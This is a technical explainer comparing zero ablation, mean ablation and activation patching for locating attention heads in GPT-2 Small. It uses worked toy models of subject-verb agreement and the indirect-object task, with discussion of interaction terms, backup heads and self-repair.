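*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) describes a similar problem, using a hypothetical example in which a model is asked which of two animals is bigger. The model's answer depends partly on facts about animals and partly on how common each animal's name is. If the dataset also includes questions about which animal is smaller, the effect of word frequency cancels out when the researcher averages the model's loss over prompts before comparing the altered model with the original, but not when the researcher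 measures the size of the change on each prompt and then averages.

They also warn that cancellation can make an explanation look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions also cancel. Head B's average of 0 on the logarithmic scale correctly shows that the head doesn't help the model tell singular subjects from plural ones. But it would be wrong to conclude from that average that head B has no effect on the verb, since removing it changes the odds by a factor of more than seven on every prompt.

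Logarithms also suit the way transformers work. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that each component adds a vector to the running representation, so it can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The relative change in y doesn't depend on the starting value in this way, so head A scores 1.72 whether y starts at 0.0025 or at 0.135. But the relative change still grows exponentially with the amount the head adds to the logit difference.

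### Heads that do both

A real head may combine a constant bias with information about number. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a set of prompts and the part that varies from prompt to prompt. Zeroing removes both parts, so the study treats a large effect of zeroing only as evidence that the head is necessary relative to its complete removal.

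In the worked model, suppose that a head favours the singular verb by m on every prompt and also favours the verb that matches the subject by d. Its scores are:

- Swap score = e^(2d) − 1
- Mean zeroing score = e^d × (e^m + e^−m) / 2 − 1

The swap score depends only on d, but the zeroing score also depends on m. A head with d = 0.5 and m = 2 has a swap score of 1.72 and a mean zeroing score of 5.20. Zeroing ranks this head well above head A, even though it carries number half as strongly.

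If we average changes in ln y instead, the bias drops out, and the results are 2d for the swap and d for zeroing. So if every head only added to the log odds, and the prompts were balanced, the two interventions would rank all heads in the same order on the logarithmic scale. If the rankings still differ on that scale, heads must affect one another's contributions, or the swap must miss part of what a head writes.

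### Heads that enable other heads

The rest of the model adds 3 to the log odds. Suppose that 2 of the 3 come from a later head, the reader, which copies the subject's number to the last word of the prompt. The reader can find the subject only because an early head, C, marks it. C marks singular and plural subjects the same way and has no other effect on the verb.

Swapping head C's value changes nothing, so its swap score is 0. Setting the value to zero stops the reader from finding the subject, so the reader adds nothing and the log odds fall by 2 on both prompts. This gives head C a zeroing score of 6.39. The reader has the same zeroing score, but its swap score is e⁴ − 1 = 53.6. Even after taking logarithms, the two interventions give different results for head C, since zeroing it raises ln y by 2 on average and swapping it has no effect.

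Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with two prompts, one about which country Angela Merkel leads and one about which country Joe Biden leads. Patching from one prompt to the other does not detect components that recognise a political leader or indicate that the answer is a country, although zeroing those components could affect the answer.

This also suggests that a swap could detect head C if the two prompts differed in something the head responds to, such as which noun is the subject. For example, "The mother behind the cars" and "Behind the mother the cars" contain the same words but have different subjects. A head that marks subjects should have different values on the two prompts. But most of the words also change position, so a researcher would need further prompts to distinguish a head that marks subjects from one that responds to position.

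Head C can get a nonzero score only if it affects the choice between the two verb forms, even indirectly. Zhang and Nanda note that a head that raises both answers equally doesn't change the logit difference. It doesn't change y either. A head that raised the logits of all verbs equally after "The kids gently" would score zero under both interventions, unless later layers used its output to choose between "admire" and "admires".

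A head can be an enabling head even if its output changes with the subject's number. Suppose a head copies the whole subject noun to a later word, and later layers use this copy only to recognise that the sentence has a subject. Changing "mother" to "mothers" changes the head's output, and zeroing the head damages agreement, but the swap score is zero. Mueller (2024) discusses the general problem in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. If a hiker sees a boulder rolling downhill, ducks and survives, surviving depended on ducking and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, the head depends on the subject's number and the verb depends on the head, but none of the number's effect on the verb has to pass through the head.

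Zeroing a head may also do general damage. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, warn that a loss after removal can reflect mere disruption. Suppose that zeroing a head disturbs the later layers and halves all log odds. They fall from 6 to 3 on the singular prompt and from 2 to 1 on the plural one, so the scores are 19.1 and 1.72, with a mean of 10.4. This is the highest zeroing score in the model so far, although the head may have nothing to do with grammar.

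### Number in the value vectors

The last 1 of the 3 comes from head D, which always gives the subject the same attention weight and copies the subject's number from its value vector. Head D scores 6.39 if we swap its whole output, 0 if we swap only its attention weights, and 1.72 if we set its output to zero.

Only the weights-only swap distinguishes head A from head D. Under that swap, head A scores the full 6.39 if it encodes number entirely in where it attends, while head D scores zero. A researcher who swapped only the weights could mistake head D for an enabling head such as C, since both would score zero on the swap and above zero on the zero intervention.

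Li and colleagues use two measures that help separate these cases. They start from the difference in log odds between two conditions, rather than scoring a head on one prompt at a time. Removal is, in effect, the share of this difference that zeroing a head eliminates. Recovery is how closely they can reproduce the difference by giving the head its average value from the opposite condition.

In the worked model, the log odds of the singular verb are 6 on the singular prompt and −2 on the plural prompt, a difference of 8. The table compares Finlayson and colleagues' scores with the corresponding shares of this difference.

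| Head | Swap score | Mean zeroing score | Recovery | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (number in attention weights) | 6.39 | 1.72 | 25% | 25% |
| B (constant bias) | 0 | 2.76 | 0% | 0% |
| C (marks the subject) | 0 | 6.39 | 0% | 50% |
| D (number in value vectors), output swapped | 6.39 | 1.72 | 25% | 25% |
| D, only attention weights swapped | 0 | 1.72 | 0% | 25% |
| Reader | 53.6 | 6.39 | 50% | 50% |

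Head B no longer looks important under either intervention. The two interventions still give different results for head C, and for head D if the swap leaves out its value vectors. The removal column adds up to more than 100% even if we count head D only once, because zeroing head C also removes the reader's contribution.

When Li and colleagues tested their two measures on a real model, Pythia-410M, the measures sometimes agreed closely. They gave the model sequences of symbols, varied the numbers of Bs and Cs, and measured its preference between two answer words. When all the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 90.6% of the effect of the counts, and patching it recovered 97.4%. When all the Cs came first, zeroing a set of 12 heads removed 65.5%, and patching them recovered 75.9%. But they had searched for heads that did well on both measures, so the results show that such heads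 exist but don't show that the measures usually agree.

### When swapping shows more than zeroing

The two interventions can also disagree in the opposite direction. For example, a different model could have two heads, F and G, that each write 1 in favour of the verb that matches the subject. A later layer adds the two values and multiplies the sum by 3, but its output is limited to between −3 and 3. With both heads working, the sum is 2, so the layer adds its maximum of 3 to the log odds of the right form.

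If we zero head F, the sum falls to 1. Head G's contribution is enough by itself for the layer to still add 3, so the score is 0. If we instead give head F its value from the swapped prompt, it writes −1, which cancels head G's contribution. The layer then adds nothing, the log odds fall by 3, and the score is 19.1.

| Head F | Head G | Sum | Added to the log odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (as it is) | +1 | 2 | 3 | – |
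| 0 (zeroed) | +1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 (swapped) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 19.1 |

Swapping doesn't reveal every redundant head either. If head F writes 3 and head G writes 1, zeroing either of them still has no effect. Swapping head F changes the sum from 4 to −2, so the layer adds −3 and the score is e⁶ − 1, or about 402. Swapping head G lowers the sum to 2, and the layer still adds its maximum, so head G has no effect under either intervention.

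Mueller, one of Finlayson's co-authors in 2021, compares such cases to two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so taking one away makes no difference. Mueller recommends both removing a component when it is active and inserting a high value when it is not. The swap-number intervention is one way to do the second, because it inserts evidence for the other verb form. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet found truly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each can still be detected. Zeroing can also miss a head's importance when backup heads, which become active when another head stops working, make up for its loss.

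Even without redundancy, replacing a component's signal with a contrary one affects the output more than removing the signal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, imagine a classifier that relies entirely on one component and has two possible inputs, each with its own label. If the component's information is missing, a sensible classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5. If the component takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label. The agreement ratio y would be 1 when the information is missing and infinite when the value comes from the other input.

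Head A's scores of 1.72 and 6.39 reflect the same difference. But swapping moves ln y twice as far as zeroing for every head that carries number and simply adds to the log odds, so swap scores are higher but the order of these heads stays the same. The ranking changes only if there is something like the cap in the model of heads F and G.

### Sensitivity to number and dependence on the head

These cases suggest that swapping measures how sensitive the choice of verb is to the number information in a head, while zeroing measures how much the choice depends on the head's whole output. A head can therefore rank high on one and low on the other without either measurement being wrong.

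*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It selects heads with a fast approximation to activation patching, then zeroes growing sets of heads to measure how much the model's behaviour depends on them. It treats the two methods separately because patching restores one head's normal value in a run on a corrupted prompt, while zeroing removes heads from a run on a clean prompt.

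The two interventions also rank real components differently. Li and Janson compared them on a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the right name, "Mary" or "John". For each of the model's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, they set its value to zero or replaced it with the value from a prompt with different names. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.590. Li and Janson measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, in any direction, rather than relative changes in y, so the disagreement can't come from averaging ratios the way head B's did. Constant biases may still contribute to it, because removing a bias counts as a change on every prompt under this measure.

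*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found that zeroing and patching can have their largest effects in different layers. The study tested three heads in each layer of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a dataset about multiplication, both interventions had their largest effects in layers 12 and 13 for heads 0 and 1. For head 2, zeroing had its largest effect in layer 0, but patching had its largest effect in layer 6. This could happen if the early head enables later ones, but the pattern alone doesn't show that it does.

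### Heads 0-10 and 2-8

At least three of these mechanisms could explain why heads 0-10 and 2-8 stood out only when Finlayson and colleagues set heads to zero.

One possible explanation is a constant bias, as in head B. Head 0-10 has a positive average in every sentence structure, which a bias towards either verb form would produce. Scores with opposite signs for singular and plural subjects would be strong evidence of a bias, but the published averages combine singular and plural subjects.

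Another possibility is that the heads carry number in their value vectors, as head D does. Head 0-10 attends steadily to the second word, which is usually the subject, so it could copy the subject's number and still score close to zero if Finlayson and colleagues swapped only attention weights. This can't be the whole explanation if the head is also important in prompts like "The friend the lawyers", where the second word comes before the subject and can't carry its number. Head 2-8 attends mostly to the fifth word, which is usually the last. If the subject's number has reached that word by layer 2, the head could pass it on to later layers.

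The heads could also be enabling heads, like head C. They are in low layers, where many later heads can use what they write. GPT-2 has early heads whose output is largely independent of the words in the prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that heads 1-3, 1-8 and 2-7 write a vector that depends on the position of the current word. They don't get this information from the token they attend to, which is a marker at the start of the text. Changing "mother" to "mothers" doesn't move any words, so a swap should leave this part of their output unchanged, while zeroing would remove it. Heads 0-10 and 2-8 might do something similar, but the result for the other three heads doesn't establish that.

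Research on other tasks also gives some support for an enabling role. In the task with "Mary" and "John", *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) calls head 0-10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it attends to repeated names. According to Zhang and Nanda, the head signals that a name is repeated, which helps the model answer correctly. Later heads must use this signal, since head 0-10 acts in the bottom layer and at a word before the end of the prompt. However, *Interpretability in the Wild* found no such behaviour in head 0-10 on sequences of random tokens, so the role doesn't extend to all repeated tokens. The subject-verb agreement prompts never repeat a noun, so the head must contribute something else there.

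*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) presents evidence that GPT-2 Small works out whether a noun is singular or plural in the feed-forward block of layer 0. Removing the responsible part of the network destroyed the model's ability to make verbs agree. Head 0-10 acts just before that block, so it can't be passing on the block's result. It could still copy the word "mothers" to a later position, where the block could recognise it as plural. The finding is therefore compatible with a head that carries number in this raw form or one that only helps other heads carry it.

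A few more runs on the same prompts would separate most of these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts.

| Explanation | Zero, singular subjects | Zero, plural subjects | Swap attention weights | Swap head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | one sign | opposite sign | 0 | 0 |
| Number in value vectors | positive | positive | 0 | positive |
| Enabling other heads | positive | positive | 0 | 0 |
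| General damage | positive | positive | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so distinguishing an enabling head from general damage would take a more targeted test. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, in which a change to one component reaches only a chosen later component. If head 0-10 enables a particular later component, blocking the head's output to that component alone should do most of the harm that zeroing does. If zeroing causes general damage, blocking any single path should do much less harm.

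## How the state of other heads changes a head's measured effect

In the worked model, head C affects the verb only because a later head, the reader, uses C's output. The measured effect of changing one head can therefore depend on the state of the other heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure one form of this dependence with an interaction term, which compares a head's effect on one prompt with its effect on another.

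### The interaction term

They start with a clean prompt a and a corrupted prompt a′. M(a) and M(a′) are the head's values on the two prompts, and Y is the outcome. Each prompt can be combined with either value, which gives four runs:

| | Head's value from the clean prompt | Head's value from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on the clean prompt | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Model runs on the corrupted prompt | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) |

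In each row, only the head changes. The bottom row gives the pure indirect effect, and the top row gives what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect (Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect):

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The interaction term combines all four runs:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Subtracting the pure effect from the natural one gives the same four terms:

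NIE − PIE = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] − [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)] = INT

NIE = PIE + INT. The head changes between the same two values in both rows, so any difference between the rows must come from the rest of the model. INT is the mediated interaction in VanderWeele's four-way decomposition of the total effect.

Suppose the outcome is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Giving the head its corrupted value in the clean run lowers the outcome from 4 to 2.5, so the natural effect is 1.5. Giving the head its clean value in the corrupted run raises the outcome from 0 to 0.5, so the pure effect is 0.5. The interaction is the difference, 1, so two thirds of the head's effect on the clean prompt depends on the rest of the model also being in its clean state.

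### When the direction of patching matters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction. It is the product of three quantities:

- how far the head's output moves between the two prompts
- how far everything else in the running representation moves, at the point where the head writes
- how sharply the outcome curves in the region between the four runs

If a different pair of prompts moves both the head and its surroundings half as far, and the curvature is no greater, the limit on the interaction falls to a quarter of its previous value. The interaction is zero if the head or its surroundings don't move, or if their effects on the outcome are additive.

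The direction of patching determines which row of the table a researcher measures. If interactions are small, both directions should rank heads in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this for subject-verb agreement, but not for their other tasks:

| Task | Rank correlation between the two directions |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Indirect-object identification, unrelated names | 0.509 |
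| The same task in GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |

In indirect-object identification, the model must choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". In the version with unrelated names, the corrupted prompt has three new names, none repeated. When the corrupted prompt instead differs by a single replaced name, the interactions nearly vanish and the two rankings almost match, so the results depend on the choice of prompts as well as the task.

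A small interaction isn't always a good sign, because prompts that are too similar may not change the information a head works with. With the single-name change, none of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, ranks in the top 26 under patching. With unrelated names, one of them ranks second.

The figure for gender bias looks low compared with Vig and colleagues' linear fit, which explained 78% of the variance, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.88. The difference may be partly because a rank correlation gives the many heads with effects near zero, whose order changes easily, as much weight as the few important ones.

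For subject-verb agreement, the direction of patching is unlikely to explain the gap between the swap-number and zero interventions in GPT-2 Small, given the correlation of 0.996.

The result doesn't show that interactions are small when a head is set to zero. Zero is usually not the head's value on either prompt, and it may be much further from the original value than the swapped value is. If a head's output has length 10 and swapping the subject moves it by 1, zeroing moves it ten times as far. With the same surroundings and curvature, the upper bound on the interaction is then ten times as high.

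### Prompt sets that contain both members of each pair

The two directions may match on subject-verb agreement for another reason. They must give the same average if the clean prompts include both the singular and the plural version of every sentence and the outcome is the log odds of the right verb.

Let s and p be the singular and plural prompts, and let L be the log odds of the singular verb. On the singular prompt, inserting the head's plural value lowers the log odds of the right verb by:

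A = L(s) − L(s, M(p))

On the plural prompt, the right verb is the plural one, so its log odds are −L. Inserting the head's singular value lowers them by:

B = L(p, M(s)) − L(p)

Switching which prompt counts as clean only exchanges A and B:

| Clean prompt | Natural effect | Pure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | A | B | A − B |
| Plural | B | A | B − A |
| Average | (A + B) / 2 | (A + B) / 2 | 0 |

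Suppose A is 2 and B is 0.5. The interaction is 1.5 with the singular prompt as clean and −1.5 with the plural one. Neither is small, but they cancel in the average. On a fully balanced set, the two rankings would have a correlation of exactly 1 regardless of the heads' behavior. A correlation of 0.996 is therefore strong evidence of small interactions only if the clean prompts are not balanced in this way. Computing the interaction separately for singular and plural clean prompts would avoid the cancellation.

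The equality doesn't hold for relative changes in y, which give a rise in ln y more weight than an equal fall.

### The indirect-object circuit

Interactions are easiest to interpret when researchers already know what the heads do. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced GPT-2 Small's behaviour on the indirect-object task to 26 heads and grouped them by role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed all three quantities for these heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names. They measured the outcome as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

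| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Natural effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-9 | name mover: copies the right name to the output | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9-6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 8-6 | S-inhibition: steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5-5 | induction: helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
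| 0-10 | duplicate token: attends to repeated names | −0.012 (129) | 0.184 | 0.172 (16) |
| 10-7 | negative name mover: makes the right name less likely | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9-9 has the largest pure effect of the 144 heads. Giving it its clean value in a run on the corrupted prompt raises the logit difference by 2.575, because the head writes the correct name. But giving it its corrupted value in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. A researcher who patched only on the clean prompt would rank head 9-9 twelfth and would conclude that head 9-6, another name mover, reduces the logit difference.

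Head 8-6 shows the opposite pattern. Inserting its clean value into the corrupted run has almost no effect, but the clean run depends on it more than on any other head. It works by influencing the name movers, so it is useful only when they can respond. Ranking heads by their pure effects would therefore miss most of the heads that detect the repetition and pass this on.

Head 0-10 had a strong effect when Finlayson and colleagues zeroed it, and here almost all of its effect comes from interaction. This supports the view that the head enables other heads on this task. The interaction term can't test the same idea for agreement, because it is zero for any head whose output is the same on the singular and plural prompts.

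These are averages over very varied prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average.

### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* also found eight "backup" name movers by removing the three main ones together and looking for other heads that then contributed to the answer. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well these backups work. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response makes up for some of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of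 their individual effects.

Removing a backup head that does nothing until another head fails has no effect on the intact model, and neither does removing an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on measurements of single heads in the intact model can't always distinguish the two. Their method measures the effect of removing each head, first with the name movers in place and then without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best single-head score they tested.

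The label "backup" fits some of the eight heads better than others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how each head's effect on the logit difference changed once the name movers were gone. Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (10-10, 10-1 and 9-0) had about the same effect as before. Head 10-2 fits the label better, because its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11-2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

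The interaction term doesn't identify these heads reliably. Head 10-2 has an interaction of only −0.07, while head 10-10, which hardly responds to the loss of the name movers, has one of −0.37. The term measures how a head's effect depends on the rest of the model as a whole, so it can't show which other heads are responsible.

### Compensation after a head is removed

Backup heads are one example of later parts of a model partly compensating for the loss of an earlier part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's original top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally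 lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next word, with the change in that logit when they replaced the output. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. They found such restoration for many later heads across several models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model even did better without the head.

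Compensation doesn't require a backup that takes over a missing head's job. Researchers have described at least two other ways it can happen.

Removing a head can change the output by less than the head contributed, because a later component stops opposing it. Suppose one head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found heads on the indirect-object task that suppress the right name less once the name movers are removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation in general is the release of opposition that was already present. Loss of opposition can also occur together with backup, in which other heads contribute more after the removal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M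 one at a time, and the backup response grew while the suppression fell towards zero.

The second is normalisation. Before GPT-2 computes its logits, it divides the final running representation by a factor that depends on the representation's size. Removing a head usually makes the representation smaller, so the model scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling alone compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

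Normalisation can completely hide a head's contribution to agreement. Suppose the log odds of the right verb are 4, and a head in the last layer contributes 0.2. Zeroing the head leaves 3.8. If zeroing also shrinks the representation by 5%, which is about what Rushing and Nanda saw for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, normalisation scales the log odds back up to 3.8 / 0.95 = 4. The head's zeroing score is then zero. This may be one reason no single head in GPT-2 Small's top layers had a strong effect when Finlayson and colleagues zeroed it.

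A simple model of McGrath and colleagues' shows how a backup can hide a head from the zero intervention but not from the swap. A main component normally writes a value u, and a backup writes nothing as long as it does. If the main component writes anything else, the backup writes u itself. Applied to agreement, let u be 3 on a singular prompt and −3 on a plural one, measured in log odds of the singular verb. On the singular prompt:

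| Main component | Backup | Log odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (as it is) | 0 | 3 | – |
| 0 (zeroed) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| −3 (swapped) | 3 | 0 | 19.1 |

If a backup head can replace a main head's missing signal, zeroing the main head doesn't change the output, even when the main head produces the whole effect in the intact model. Swapping still gives the main head a high score, because the backup can't both replace the missing signal and cancel the contrary signal that the swap introduces.

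McGrath and colleagues warn that a component may be important even if removing it has little effect, because other components can compensate. This compensation is usually only partial, so removal still gives some information. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional reduction in their measured effects often won't change which ones a researcher picks out. The risk of overlooking an important head is greatest when the head is borderline, or when the task is narrow and compensation may be complete.

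*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for animacy (whether a noun refers to something alive) from four models, then searched again for a backup. It found no strong, compact one in any of them, though it couldn't rule out one spread over many components. Nobody seems to have run the same kind of test on the heads that Finlayson and colleagues identified, so it is unclear how much compensation affected those heads' zeroing scores.

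### Why single-head scores need not add up

Single-head scores can fail to add up even on a logarithmic scale. For two heads, A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write:

effect of replacing both = effect of A alone + effect of B alone + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is the change in either head's effect when the other's clean value is replaced. It is positive when each head can compensate for the loss of the other. For example, if replacing either head's value alone leaves the metric unchanged but replacing both lowers it by 3, the individual effects add up to 0 and the cross-interaction is 3. The cross-interaction is negative when one head depends on the other. In the worked model, zeroing head C, the reader head or both lowers the log odds by 2 in each case, so the cross-interaction is −2.

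In GPT-2 Small, heads 8-6 and 5-5 have separate effects of 1.214 and 1.082 on the indirect-object task, which add up to about 2.30. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so replacing both has a combined effect of only about 1.79. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repeated name or passes on that information.

Feed-forward blocks can also compensate for each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on prompts where it must complete a time span with an end year later than the start year. Replacing the layer 1 block with its average output lowered the outcome by 0.374, and replacing the layer 2 block lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

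The effect of replacing a larger group of heads can change sign depending on the state of the other heads. When the indirect-object circuit is intact, replacing the values of the 118 heads outside it lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit's clean values have been replaced, replacing those of the other 118 heads raises the difference by 1.08. As a result, on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less than replacing only the circuit's 26.

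Some search methods assume that effects add up, because this greatly reduces the computation needed. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes several that replace many components at once and use the combined effects to estimate or locate individual contributions. Without assuming that effects add up, a complete search has to test combinations. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test. *Interpretability in the Wild* could find the backup name movers because it had already identified the three heads to remove together.

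## Zero, average and swapped values compared as replacements

A head's measured effect also depends on what replaces its value. Zero and the value from the swapped prompt are two of the options, and each preserves a different part of the head's output.

### What each replacement removes and keeps

On the agreement prompts, a head's output can have three parts. One is the same on every prompt, such as a signal that a verb is due. Another changes with the subject's number. The rest changes with other things, such as which noun is the subject. The common replacements treat these parts differently:

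| Replacement | Constant part | Subject's number | Other variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | removed | removed | removed |
| Average over a dataset | kept | removed | removed |
| Value from a random prompt | kept | right or wrong by chance | taken from the other prompt |
| Value from a matched prompt | kept | reversed | kept |
| Learned constant | set to whatever does least harm | removed | removed |

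*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers averages and random prompts to zero partly because they keep the constant part of a head's output. A researcher can then study one task and ignore the general processing of grammar. This helps in finding heads that carry grammatical number, but it hides heads like head C in the worked model, which marks singular and plural subjects in the same way. Only zero changes the output of a head that writes the same thing on every prompt.

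Averaging also requires choosing a dataset and deciding whether to pool word positions. If 80% of the subjects in the dataset are singular, the average is closer to the head's singular value and so keeps some information about number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) takes a separate average at each position, while Gong and colleagues pool all positions. Suppose a head marks the subject by writing 1 at "mother" in "The mother behind the cars" and 0 at the other four words. If the subject is the second word of every prompt, separate averages preserve the mark, but a pooled average erases it by putting 0.2 at every word.

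### Learned constants

Li and Janson propose "optimal ablation", which replaces a component's value with the constant that does least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

M(x) is the model's normal prediction on prompt x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. a* has no formula, so the average is used as a starting value and improved by gradient descent.

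The argument for this constant depends on the difference between deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A constant can't depend on the prompt, so every constant deletes the same information. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

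By this measure, most of the effect of zeroing is spoofing. On the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John", the optimal constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component of GPT-2 Small. It did 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as values from random prompts. Li and Janson's correlation of 0.590 between the rankings from zeroing and from matched prompts is one of several they calculated:

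| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.825 |
| Random prompt | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

Zero is the outlier, and even a plain average gives a ranking much closer to that of the matched swap.

However, optimal ablation measures only the value of what a head conveys about the particular prompt, so it can miss heads the model needs. If a head writes the same thing on every prompt, as head C does, the best constant is the head's own output, so its score is zero.

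### The objection to zero

An attention head's output is normally nonzero. Its attention weights sum to 1, so it writes a mixture of value vectors, which is close to zero only if those vectors are small or cancel out. Later layers have therefore had little or no training on the input they receive when a researcher zeroes a head. Li and Subramani call zero "an arbitrary value to the model". In GPT-2 this is literally true, because moving a bias out of a head changes the effect of zeroing that head without changing the intact model.

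*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing a head irrelevant to a task may disturb later components that are relevant. The study cut models down to the components needed for one task. It had to keep more components to preserve performance when it replaced the discarded ones with zeros instead of averages.

Normalisation adds to the problem because it rescales everything that remains after a head is removed. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head changed the size of the running representation more than the other replacements they tried, especially for head 11-3 in GPT-2 Small. For another head in the same layer, all the replacements caused about the same rescaling.

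Unnatural values can reverse the sign of a head's apparent effect. Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the repeated name in the "Mary" and "John" task, then restored one head's normal value at a time. Restoring head 0-10 seemed to make the model worse, although this head normally helps. They found that the noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention to the earlier occurrence of the name. The problem did not occur when they replaced the name with another name instead. Zeroing a head is a different intervention, but it carries the same kind of risk.

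An average can also be a value that the head never writes. For example, a head that writes +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones has an average of 0. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges the objection that averages can take a model outside its normal range in an unprincipled way, but uses them and reports that they give much more complete circuits than activation patching.

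Only a value from a real prompt is certain to be one the head can produce. *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives this as a reason to use matched prompts. But even a value from a real prompt can be unnatural in its new setting. If a researcher swaps only one head's value, later layers receive evidence for both a singular and a plural subject.

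### The case for zero

Unlike swapping, zeroing a head requires no second prompt. This hardly matters for subject-verb agreement, because changing "mother" to "mothers" is easy. Li and Janson point out that a good matched prompt may be hard or impossible to find for other tasks, especially for more general behaviour, and that choosing one is a matter of judgement. The choice of prompt also limits what the test can detect, so swapping the subject's number misses heads like C that zeroing can find.

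*Thinking Sparks!* also gives a practical reason for using zero. In preliminary experiments, the kinds of average that were feasible to compute often distinguished poorly between groups of heads.

Zeroing can also rank heads consistently. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zeroed each of a model's 144 heads on a copying task and found a rank correlation of 0.974 between the head rankings from two separate sets of prompts. Zeroing the top five heads from the first set did more damage on the second set than zeroing random heads or heads from the same layers. But the evidence that these heads were specific to copying was not robust, so a stable ranking may still reflect general importance.

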